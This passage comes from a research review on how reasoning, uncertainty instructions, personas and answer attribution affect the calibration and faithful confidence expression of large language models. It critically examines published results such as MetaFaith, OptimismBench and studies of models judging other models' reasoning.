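Differences between tasks explain much of the variation in these results. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.30 when 60% of its answers are right and 0.15 when 75% are. Reasoning that raises its accuracy toward 90% therefore improves its calibration, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real models come fairly close to this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. For three of the four models that Mei and colleagues tested, ECE and accuracy had a nearly perfect negative correlation across datasets. For the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the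 correlation was −0.69. Changes in accuracy account for the opposite results on GPQA and SimpleQA, but not for the calibration gains on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely changed.

The choice of models matters as well. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning within the same reasoning models. A model trained to check its answers may be better calibrated than one that isn't, and making it think for longer may not improve its calibration further or may even worsen it.

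How researchers measure confidence can even reverse the result. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models with and without reasoning on questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it identified the answers to reject, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

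| Confidence measure | No reasoning | Step-by-step prompt | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The reasoning usually mentions the answer before the model gives it, so the answer's token probability is high whether or not the answer is correct. To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning for 3,900 questions from another dataset, without changing the answer itself. The score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This mechanism could also explain part of the miscalibration in the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, which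 used token probabilities after explanations.

Agreement does not always help. On a test of recognising cat and dog breeds, where reasoning slightly reduced accuracy, a step-by-step prompt lowered the score for agreement from 0.53 to 0.26. These results are also not fully consistent with those of Yoon and colleagues, because the model trained to reason was worse than the ordinary one at assessing its own answers on all four image datasets. The models were smaller than in their study, the questions involved pictures, and the self-assessment was the probability of "yes" rather than a written confidence level. Any of these might explain the difference, but nobody has tested them separately.

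Even when only stated confidence is measured, the apparent effect of prompting for reasoning depends on the score used. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs as the answer key. Asking for a brief rationale lowered the ECE of one small model, Gemma-4-E4B-IT, on three graphs, but did not consistently raise its AUROC. Their ECE squares the gaps, so its values aren't comparable with those above. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.358 for the smaller models and 0.448 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones.

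Kumar and colleagues tried five prompts. The one that combined labelled examples with a request for reasoning led to the most false causal links stated with at least 80% confidence. True links are rare among all possible pairs, but three of the prompt's five examples were true links, which may have made the models more likely to report one. The result is a reason to be cautious about that prompt, but it doesn't show that the examples and the request for reasoning interfered with each other.

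### When a model reads another model's reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers with and without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The judge had to say "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without doing any reasoning of its own first. The figures below are for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The last column, which the paper calls overconfidence, shows the percentage of all answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted.

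| Source of the answers | Judge | Accepted, answer only → with reasoning | Wrongly accepted, answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 34.6% → 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 22.0% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | GPT-4o | 52.8% → 91.6% | 9.2% → 46.8% |
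| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% → 69.8% | 6.2% → 33.8% |

When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the weak judge accepted answers far more readily, while the two strong judges in the table became stricter and accepted fewer wrong answers. Claude also rejected more right answers, which rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of all answers. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, led even the strong judges to accept more wrong answers. Claude accepted about one in eight of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the reasoning and nearly two in three with it.

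On easy questions, the same tendency to accept answers too readily can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As a judge, it accepted 99% of answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 74%, and the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it also accepted 87% of the wrong answers, up from 40%. With so few wrong answers, overall accuracy can't show whether a judge is good at finding them.

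How smoothly the reasoning read also affected the judges' decisions. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions, leaving its answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end.

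Calibration also depends on what the judge is asked to do with the reasoning. In a procedure they call introspection, Mei and colleagues passed a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked for a new confidence figure for the original answer. A neutral request slightly raised average ECE, while a request to find flaws in the reasoning lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. Introspection improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the models. Claude became more overconfident, so its calibration did not worsen because introspection lowered its confidence too far. The improvement in the other models may not come entirely from the extra round of reasoning, since a request to look for flaws also tells the model to doubt the answer.

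## What do instructions about uncertainty do to calibration?

Prompting a model to reason step by step changes its confidence indirectly, through the text it writes before answering. Instructions about uncertainty address confidence directly, but they differ in what they require of the model.

| What the instruction does | Phrase from a real prompt |
|---|---|
| Asks for a number | "Give ONLY the guess and probability" |
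| Tells the model to be cautious | "express a tendency toward caution and humility" |
| Tells it to find the sources of its uncertainty | "identify where your uncertainty originates" |
| Tells it that it has good insight into its own confidence | "you have a precise internal sense of how confident or uncertain you are" |

The prompt to give a number comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023). The other phrases come from prompts used in *MetaFaith* (Liu et al.).

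A request for a numerical confidence doesn't specify whether it should be higher or lower, and the number the model gives can be a weak signal of whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang gave five open-weight models finished answers and had them write only the probability that each was correct. The models rated the correct answer just 5.6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted variant of the correct answer with the dataset's main version raised the probability by 11.4 points.

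Instructions to be cautious lower a model's confidence even for answers that don't warrant it, and so do the warnings against overconfidence in some forecasting prompts. *SteerConf* averages over cautious and confident prompts instead of relying on one tone.

Asking a model to look for sources of uncertainty is more selective. If the model finds an ambiguous word in one question and none in the next, it has a reason to treat them differently. An instruction to consider a speaker's knowledge and motives can work in the same way. Telling a model that it has good insight adds no information about the question, so it can only help if the model already has a usable signal of its own confidence but fails to express it.

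### Asking a model to hedge

Liu and colleagues started with simple requests, such as one to convey confidence "as a human would". They sorted answers into ten bands by internal confidence, averaged the faithfulness score within each band, and then averaged the ten band scores. Because each band counts equally, a model can't score well just by sounding certain on questions where its internal confidence is high. If it never hedges, the faithfulness of each answer equals its internal confidence, so its overall score is about 0.5.

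Without a request to hedge, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over the ten datasets. Choosing the best simple prompt for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The requests made models hedge more, but often in the wrong places. For 14 of the 16 models, the firmness of the model's wording did not correlate significantly with its internal confidence across datasets.

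Adding longer instructions to a simple request to hedge had mixed effects. Giving the model a "shy and bashful personality" lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of GPT-4o-mini from 0.57 to 0.54, but raised the score of one Qwen model by 0.04 and left two Llama models unchanged. Adding four worked examples of how to think through uncertainty raised the scores of all five models by 0.02 to 0.08. Every prompt in this comparison also contained the request to hedge, so the results can't show what the examples would do without it. Liu and colleagues also tried combining several of these strategies, but report only that early tests showed no benefit.

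### How MetaFaith builds its prompts

MetaFaith uses one language model to write instructions for another. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "master prompt" that explained the goal and described one of three strategies, and asked each for ten instructions. One strategy is to have the instructed model reflect on its confidence before it answers. Another is to tell it that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately detect how confident it is. The third combines that claim with a list of phrases and the probabilities people associate with them, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.51 for "about even". The instruction goes into the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, while the simple request to hedge stays with the question. Instructions written by people worked about as well in early tests.

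The combined strategy gave the best results. Averaged over the ten datasets, it raised faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no request and by up to 0.24 over the simple request, with little change in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also had three graduate students compare MetaFaith answers with answers to the simple request, in 120 comparisons covering 40 questions and three models. The students preferred the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time because those answers communicated uncertainty more helpfully and reliably.

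These gains are hard to interpret because the faithfulness score alone can't distinguish a model that hedges in the right places from one that simply hedges more. A model that wrote every answer in the same half-certain tone, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, because its internal confidence would differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.25 across the ten bands. The highest average that any model reached with MetaFaith on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, was also 0.75. The students' preferences are some evidence of a real improvement, but the students judged how useful the wording was, not whether it matched the model's internal confidence.

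Combining two of the published comparisons on PopQA gives a two-by-two test of the claim about insight and the list of phrases. The figures below average the results for instructions written by GPT-4o and by Claude.

| Model | Simple request | With claim of insight | With phrase list | With both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.600 | 0.690 | 0.665 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
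| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.720 | 0.685 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.510 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.530 | 0.730 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.885 |

Using both instructions was at least as good as using either alone, so a developer would have no reason to remove one. But for all four models, the combined improvement was smaller than the sum of the separate improvements, by 0.03 to 0.155. It was also smaller than the Bliss model from pharmacology predicts, though by less (0.015 for Gemini and 0.09 for Llama).

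The two components can interact this way without disrupting each other. Both encourage an overly decisive model to hedge, so whichever comes second has less left to correct. Some answers may also have gone from too decisive to too hesitant. Average decisiveness in each condition would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the interaction has no confidence interval.

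### Can accuracy-based methods make a model less faithful?

Liu and colleagues also combined the simple request with three methods meant to match confidence to accuracy, testing them on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which rescales confidence by a single number fitted on separate questions, did little harm. The faithfulness score rose in eight of the 16 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in three.

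The other two methods reduced it sharply. With the simple request alone, scores were between 0.51 and 0.62. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR), which prompts the model to go through relevant facts and reflect before giving its confidence, lowered them to between 0.17 and 0.29. SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the most relevant words, lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.17. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibrating a model for accuracy can make its wording less faithful.

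These drops are suspiciously large. A model that hedged as misleadingly as possible would sound certain when its internal confidence was low and doubtful when it was high. If each answer made one claim and there were answers in all ten bands, even that model would score at least 0.2. Every SAR score is below 0.2, and the FaR scores are close to it.

Empty bands are a likely cause. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, explain that empty bands can make this score unstable or too low when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range. SAR is a way of estimating confidence, so its low scores may reflect a different estimate rather than worse hedging. FaR, the only prompt of the three, may well make a model's wording less faithful, but these figures are a poor measure of how much.

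### Reasoning models became more accurate but no more faithful

Gani, Liu and colleagues tested whether MetaFaith's gains carry over to reasoning models. Their prompt combined claimed insight with a phrase list and added a request to express confidence "In your reasoning trace". They scored each step of the reasoning for decisiveness and compared it with three measures of internal confidence. The first combined the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote with its hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts the next token. The second measured how much more probable the most likely next tokens were than the alternatives. For the third, they restarted the reasoning ten times from the same point and counted how often the new continuation agreed with the original step.

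They also changed the faithfulness score to cover only the range of confidence that a model uses, which avoids empty bands. The table gives averages over five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, stories that require reasoning, and expert-level questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1-8B, no instruction → with instruction | QwQ-32B, no instruction → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% → 55.4% | 58.5% → 59.1% |
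| Faithfulness, using hidden states | 0.771 → 0.766 | 0.734 → 0.739 |
| Faithfulness, using next-token probabilities | 0.784 → 0.783 | 0.759 → 0.759 |
| Faithfulness, using repeated sampling | 0.660 → 0.654 | 0.674 → 0.679 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the smaller model, which went from 62.8% to 77.2% on competition mathematics. One example suggests how an instruction about uncertainty can improve answers. In a story about a photographer's studio, the model had to work out where someone would look for a lens. Without the instruction, it reasoned for 11 steps and chose the storage area. With the instruction, it took 75 steps, returned to a sentence that placed the lens in the safe, and answered correctly. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the instruction worked this way.

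Faithfulness hardly changed on any of the three measures, partly because the instruction had little effect on tone. Average decisiveness went from 0.72 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and stayed at about 0.62 for QwQ-32B. The scores also describe the models' reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues scored answers. The instruction may have made the final answers more faithful without changing the reasoning, and this experiment wouldn't detect that.

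The hedging in a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B with one trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the reasoning version wrote much less decisively (0.58 against 0.96), but its internal confidence, measured from its hidden states, was about the same (0.93 against 0.91). Its faithfulness was therefore lower (0.64 against 0.88).

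How faithful a piece of reasoning appears can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. In one legal example, QwQ-32B's reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.565. Its faithfulness was 0.870 when confidence was measured from next-token probabilities, 0.747 from hidden states and 0.615 from repeated sampling. Researchers should therefore check an instruction that appears to improve faithfulness under one measure of confidence against another.

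### Demanding doubt at every step

Some instructions make a model express so much doubt that its answers get worse. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) first studied which reasoning behaviours accompany correct answers. They had GPT-4o mark which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses from 15 models. One behaviour, "uncertainty acknowledgment", meant that the model expressed doubt or confusion. Another, "confidence calibration", meant that the model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning.

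For this second label, GPT-4o gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single response, without using stated probabilities. Despite its name, the label is very different from ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy over a group of answers.

On the text-only tests, 99.6% of responses with the "confidence calibration" label were correct, compared with 20.0% of those without it. Responses that expressed doubt were correct less often than those that didn't (51.4% against 65.3%). The first gap is probably exaggerated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it assigned the labels, and confidence looks less justified to a reader who knows the answer is wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning led to a correct answer, received the calibration label. This suggests that the label measures more than correctness, but GPT-4o also classified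 which answers were lucky guesses.

The researchers then tested two sets of instructions on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. One told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge, and recognise when it lacked information. The other required doubt at every step, including caveats where the model was fairly confident.

| Test | Confidence tied to reasoning | No instruction | Doubt at every step |
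|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

On MMLU-Pro Math, instructions that demanded doubt cut accuracy by 12.1 points (95% interval 7.7 to 16.4). Instructions that tied confidence to the reasoning raised accuracy by 3.6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.7). The differences on GPQA were not statistically significant.

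The experiment is good evidence that indiscriminate doubt can reduce this model's accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that tying confidence to reasoning helps, because that prompt contained two other instructions, either of which could explain the gain. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It also tested an extreme form of doubt, so the results don't show that an ordinary request to mention uncertainty would have the same effect.

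The "confidence calibration" label did not always follow accuracy. On MMLU-Pro Math, the demand for doubt reduced the share of responses with the label from 44.7% to 21.7%. On GPQA, it raised the share from 15.6% to 23.3%, even though accuracy was slightly lower. Widespread doubt may have been more appropriate on GPQA, because GPT-4o found logical failures in about three quarters of the model's responses there.

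A loss of accuracy can cancel out the benefit of lower confidence. The experiment didn't ask the model for its confidence, but suppose it had stated 75% on MMLU-Pro Math without any instruction and 65% with the demand for doubt. The gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown from 16.6 points to 18.7, because accuracy fell too. A test of an uncertainty instruction therefore needs to report accuracy as well as a calibration score.

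### The request for confidence also changes token probabilities

Researchers often check a model's stated confidence against its token probabilities. Kim and Kang found that these probabilities change a great deal with the prompt, even for the same answer. Using five models and four datasets, they generated answers with the prompt from Tian and colleagues, then recalculated each answer's probability after only the question and the word "Answer:".

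When the answers followed the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the same answers followed the full prompt, the AUROC was 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons because it came from the original replies. It therefore appeared to do better than token probability with the bare question and worse with the full prompt.

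Kim and Kang then added the parts of the prompt one at a time to see which mattered. In this version, the word "Guess:" always came just before the answer.

| Text before the answer | AUROC | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Adding an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Adding the rest of the answer format | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Adding the request for a probability | 0.757 | 0.732 |

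The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference, probably because models often answer a bare question with a full sentence. If the model would begin with "The capital of Australia is", then "Canberra" has a low probability as the first word, even if the model would almost always name Canberra. The instruction removes much of that uncertainty about wording, so the probability depends more on the answer itself.

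The request for a probability hardly changed how well token probabilities ranked the answers, but it raised the average token probability from 0.663 to 0.732. When "Answer:" came before the answer instead, the request lowered AUROC by 0.033. Asking about confidence can therefore change one of the measures researchers use to judge the result, although most of the change here came from the other instructions in the prompt.

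This matters for ECE too. After the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, meaning that average token probability was lower than accuracy. After the full prompt, the same models were overconfident in the same answers in all 20 combinations.

Repeated sampling doesn't avoid the problem if the extra samples come from the prompt under test. For example, GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to hedge when it consistently replied that the author of *The New Troy* was uncertain. A study that compares prompts can guard against this by measuring internal confidence for the same answers under one fixed prompt as well as under each tested prompt.

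## What does taking another perspective do to calibration?

A prompt can also change a model's judgement by introducing another person's perspective. It may tell the model to answer as a doctor, mention that the question concerns a friend, or ask why a speaker would say that a bicycle cost "about $500". These prompts give the model different tasks or information.

A persona prompt assigns the model a role, as in "You are an expert in biology", but adds no facts about the question. The model may imitate the confidence it associates with experts without answering any better.

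Other prompts change who the question is about or who gave an answer, but not the model's role. A student's chance of passing an exam doesn't depend on whether the prompt calls the student "a person" or "a close friend", so a well-calibrated model should give about the same probability for both.

A prompt can instead ask the model to work out what another person knows and wants. A speaker who says "about $500" may have forgotten the exact price, or may remember it but think that a friend doesn't need it. Only forgetting suggests that the speaker is less competent, so a model that considers both explanations has a reason to moderate its rating. Of the three approaches, only this one directly supplies alternative explanations to weigh. A model playing a detective might also look for motives, but the persona doesn't require it. When Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and backtracking from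 a model's reasoning, its calibration became much worse. That is a reason to expect reasoning about motives to help, but it doesn't show that it does.

### Changing who the question is about

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026) tests whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones. Its main test has 60 short scenarios on subjects such as exams, business and health. The model reads each scenario twice, once to estimate the probability of a good outcome, such as a student passing an exam, and once to estimate the probability that this won't happen. The two estimates should add up to 100. The measure of bias, called Skew, is

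$$\text{Skew} = P_{\text{good}} - (100 - P_{\text{bad}})$$

For one exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the model's Skew was 72 − 80, or −8. Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive Skew as optimism and negative Skew as pessimism. Average Skew was positive for 14 of 16 models and ranged from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash.

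The formula doesn't support that interpretation. It simplifies to $P_{\text{good}} + P_{\text{bad}} - 100$, so swapping the two estimates leaves Skew unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average probability of about 50% and bad outcomes about 56%, yet its Skew of +6.1 counts as optimistic. A model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would have a Skew of zero, however often the ventures failed. Skew measures whether a model's two estimates are consistent with each other. It can't measure accuracy, because the scenarios have no known outcomes.

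To check whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, the researchers compared three openings: "A person is in this situation", "You are in this situation", and "A close friend is in this situation and asks for your advice". The choice of opening made a difference of less than 2 points. Facts about the situation had a much larger effect in a separate test, where they added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario, for example that a startup had kept several customers or that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. Estimates were higher with the favourable sentence than with the unfavourable one, by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet.

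The null result makes it unlikely that the choice between these three openings has a large effect on average Skew in the models tested. The paper doesn't name these models, and it refers to "both models" in one place and "all tested models" in another, so the result may not extend far. The result is also weak evidence against flattery, because flattery could change a model's estimates without changing Skew. For example, if "you" raised the estimate of success from 60% to 70% and lowered the estimate of failure from 50% to 40%, Skew would stay at +10. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 2 points refer to Skew or to the estimates themselves, and such a shift would show only in the estimates.

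The benchmark's standard instructions may also have weakened the effect. They include the line "You are an outside observer", which contradicts "You are in this situation" if the researchers left them in place. The openings changed only a label, so the result doesn't show how calibration would change if the model were given a persona or asked to reason through what the friend knows and wants.

### Changing who gave the answer

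Models respond more strongly when the prompt changes the apparent source of an answer. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each belonging to the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They tested six open-weight chat models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, presenting each of the four options separately as the answer. They also ran the test on GPT-5.2. The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose when the answer appeared as the model's own.

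| How the model expressed confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| A percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

The averages hide large differences between models. For percentages, the gap in confidence was 35.4 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

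The improvement in ECE needs careful interpretation, because anything that lowered the models' confidence would have reduced ECE here. Each option took a turn as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the models were far too confident in all of them. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% for "own" answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for the user's. The researchers saw little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in either condition.

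The effect doesn't depend on listing the options, though. The open models stated percentages that were 8 to 17 points higher on average for their own answers on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and the original questions without their options.

The prompts differed in wording as well as in which turn contained the answer. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so either difference could be responsible. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) provides evidence that the named source matters. It found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when given a chance to change it, but this tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to a different model of similar size.

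A model might also favour answers it agrees with. Kim and Kang didn't tell models who had written the answers they rated, but the models were still 4.4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Agreement can't explain the gap that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because they compared identical answers.

Their result also doesn't show that models resist pressure from users, because the user's turn contained an answer without any claim that it was correct. In the *AfriSyCo* tests, where users insisted on a wrong answer, models often abandoned a right one. Experiments on prompt components should keep the answer in the same turn, and describe its source in the same words, in all four conditions. Otherwise, a prompt that asks the model to review "the user's answer" from an expert's perspective could lower confidence even if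 the expert persona had no effect.

### Personas, confidence and accuracy

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested how stated expertise affects confidence. They gave three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, science questions in batches of ten. In one prompt the model answered the questions, and in another it estimated how many it would get right, without answering them. They repeated both prompts for the roles of an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. The models' estimates were higher for the expert than for the layperson, but their accuracy hardly changed with the role.

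The two prompts used the persona differently. The accuracy prompt told the model that it was an expert or a layperson. The confidence prompt described a third person, "A", with that level of expertise and had the model estimate how many questions A could answer. It is sensible to expect more correct answers from an expert, and the mismatch arises because a model told to be a layperson still answers about as well as before. The experiment therefore shows that models' predictions about people depend on those people's expertise, but it does not show that a persona changes a model's confidence in its own answers.

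A second experiment used personas in both prompts. The models were assigned a race, gender and age group, then asked to estimate how many questions "you" can answer correctly. Accuracy again changed little. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were underconfident with every persona, and their confidence varied much more between personas than GPT-4o's did. Some of the underconfidence may come from asking for an estimate without an answer, which tended to lower confidence even without a persona. The differences between personas are harder to trust because the paper describes them inconsistently. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its results show that Llama 3 was more underconfident with that persona.

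*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about accuracy, from nine open-weight models and 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Each step up in the persona's education, specialisation or relevance to the task raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. If a model's confidence rose by much more than that with each step, a more qualified persona would make it more overconfident.

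Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour given to the model, could do more damage, reducing accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because the study scored each task by the worst of 12 names or six colours, and one of them will often do badly by chance. But names and colours also reduced accuracy significantly on average. Adding an instruction that such details should not affect the answer, along with two related methods, made the two largest models more robust, but these methods did not help the smaller models and often made them less accurate.

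A persona can also change calibration by changing the answers themselves. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The conditions differed only in one opening sentence, such as "You are a [role]". Confidence came from the probabilities the models assigned to the three choices.

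For 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, emergency doctor and nurse personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered ECE by a similar amount. For 201 routine cases, they often reduced accuracy, by about 10 percentage points, and made calibration worse. The personas made models recommend emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. This probably explains both results, because it helps when most patients need emergency care and hurts when few do. Since accuracy and calibration moved together, much of the change in ECE may reflect the change in accuracy.

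Making the emergency doctor "bold" or "cautious" had no consistent effect on these decisions. One model recommended emergency care in 72% of cases when cautious and 69% when bold, while another recommended it in 85% when cautious and 87% when bold. The word "cautious" is ambiguous, because a cautious doctor might send more patients to hospital or might avoid alarming them.

### What has been tested only on accuracy or style

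Studies have directly measured how changing an answer's apparent source and using some personas affect calibration against accuracy. Only *OptimismBench* tests changing the subject between "a person", "you" and "a close friend", and it measures consistency rather than calibration against accuracy. None of these studies asked a model to reason about another person's knowledge and motives.

Much other research on personas doesn't measure confidence. Examples include the accuracy results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, and *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), which gave models seven medical identities, from student to surgeon, and found no significant improvement in accuracy on medical questions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether calibration changed, because a model could answer equally well as a student and as a surgeon but be much more confident as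 a surgeon.

Studies of style show how personas change a model's wording, but not whether that wording matches its confidence. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers longer and more specialised, but less clear and direct. It also suggests that these roles encourage more cautious language, which would improve faithful calibration only if the caution appeared where the model's internal confidence was low. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) comes closer to measuring calibration. It compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, and checks them for specific claims that nothing in the task supports. A model that invents a date or a statistic is expressing more certainty than it should, but counting such claims doesn't show whether the persona raised the model's confidence or only led it to imitate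 an expert's style.

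## What happened when a worked example and an uncertainty instruction were combined?

Mühlenbernd's April 2026 study asked models to consider another person's knowledge and motives. It tested four prompts: one with this instruction, one with a worked example, one with both, and one with neither. Mühlenbernd concluded that the combined prompt was the most dependable of the four, but that the example partly interfered with the instruction. The published scores support the first conclusion only weakly and give little support to the second.

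### The human experiment

The human ratings come from *Social meaning and pragmatic reasoning*, which Solt, Mühlenbernd and Burbelko published in 2025 in the proceedings of the conference Experiments in Linguistic Meaning. They studied how the precision of a number affects listeners' impressions of the speaker. The situation should matter if listeners work out why the speaker chose that level of precision, but not if precise numbers simply sound competent.

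Each of the 371 participants read one of six everyday dialogues in one of four versions. In the bicycle dialogue, for example, Jamie says "$500" or "about $500" to an insurance agent, who needs the exact price, or to a friend, who doesn't. Participants rated how competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared, helpful, likeable and pedantic the speaker was.

Precise speakers scored higher than approximate ones on every quality except likeable. Their advantage was larger when the situation called for precision, on every quality except pedantic. The ten significant effects are therefore five main effects and five that the paper calls interactions. "Context effects" is a clearer name for the second group here, because "interaction" already refers to prompt components.

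In Solt and colleagues' two studies, the ratings depended on the situation and, to some extent, on what the speaker knew. They also correlated with the reasons participants inferred for the speaker's wording. This is the human evidence behind asking a model to think about motives, although the correlation doesn't show that the inferred reasons caused the ratings.

### The four prompts

Mühlenbernd had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the same speakers on the same scale. Under each prompt, each model rated every combination of dialogue, situation, wording and quality ten times, for a total of 1,440 ratings. The results describe older models, as their developers have since released several newer generations.

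The minimal prompt (MIN in the paper) gives the model the instructions that the human participants received, then the dialogue and the rating question. The model must reply with a single number.

The "alternative-aware" prompt (ALT) adds a chain-of-thought example before the dialogue. In the example, Jordan asks when a work meeting starts, Sam replies, "It starts at around 9," and the question is how polite Sam sounds. The sample reasoning is that Sam gave an approximate time rather than an exact one, which is appropriate and polite, so the rating is 6. The example is meant to make the model compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead.

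The "knowledge-and-motives-aware" prompt (KMA) has no example. It cautions the model that the same words can come from different states of knowledge and different motives, and instructs it not to assume any one of these unless the context supports it. The model must first list two or three plausible reasons for the wording and then "provide a balanced social evaluation of the speaker".

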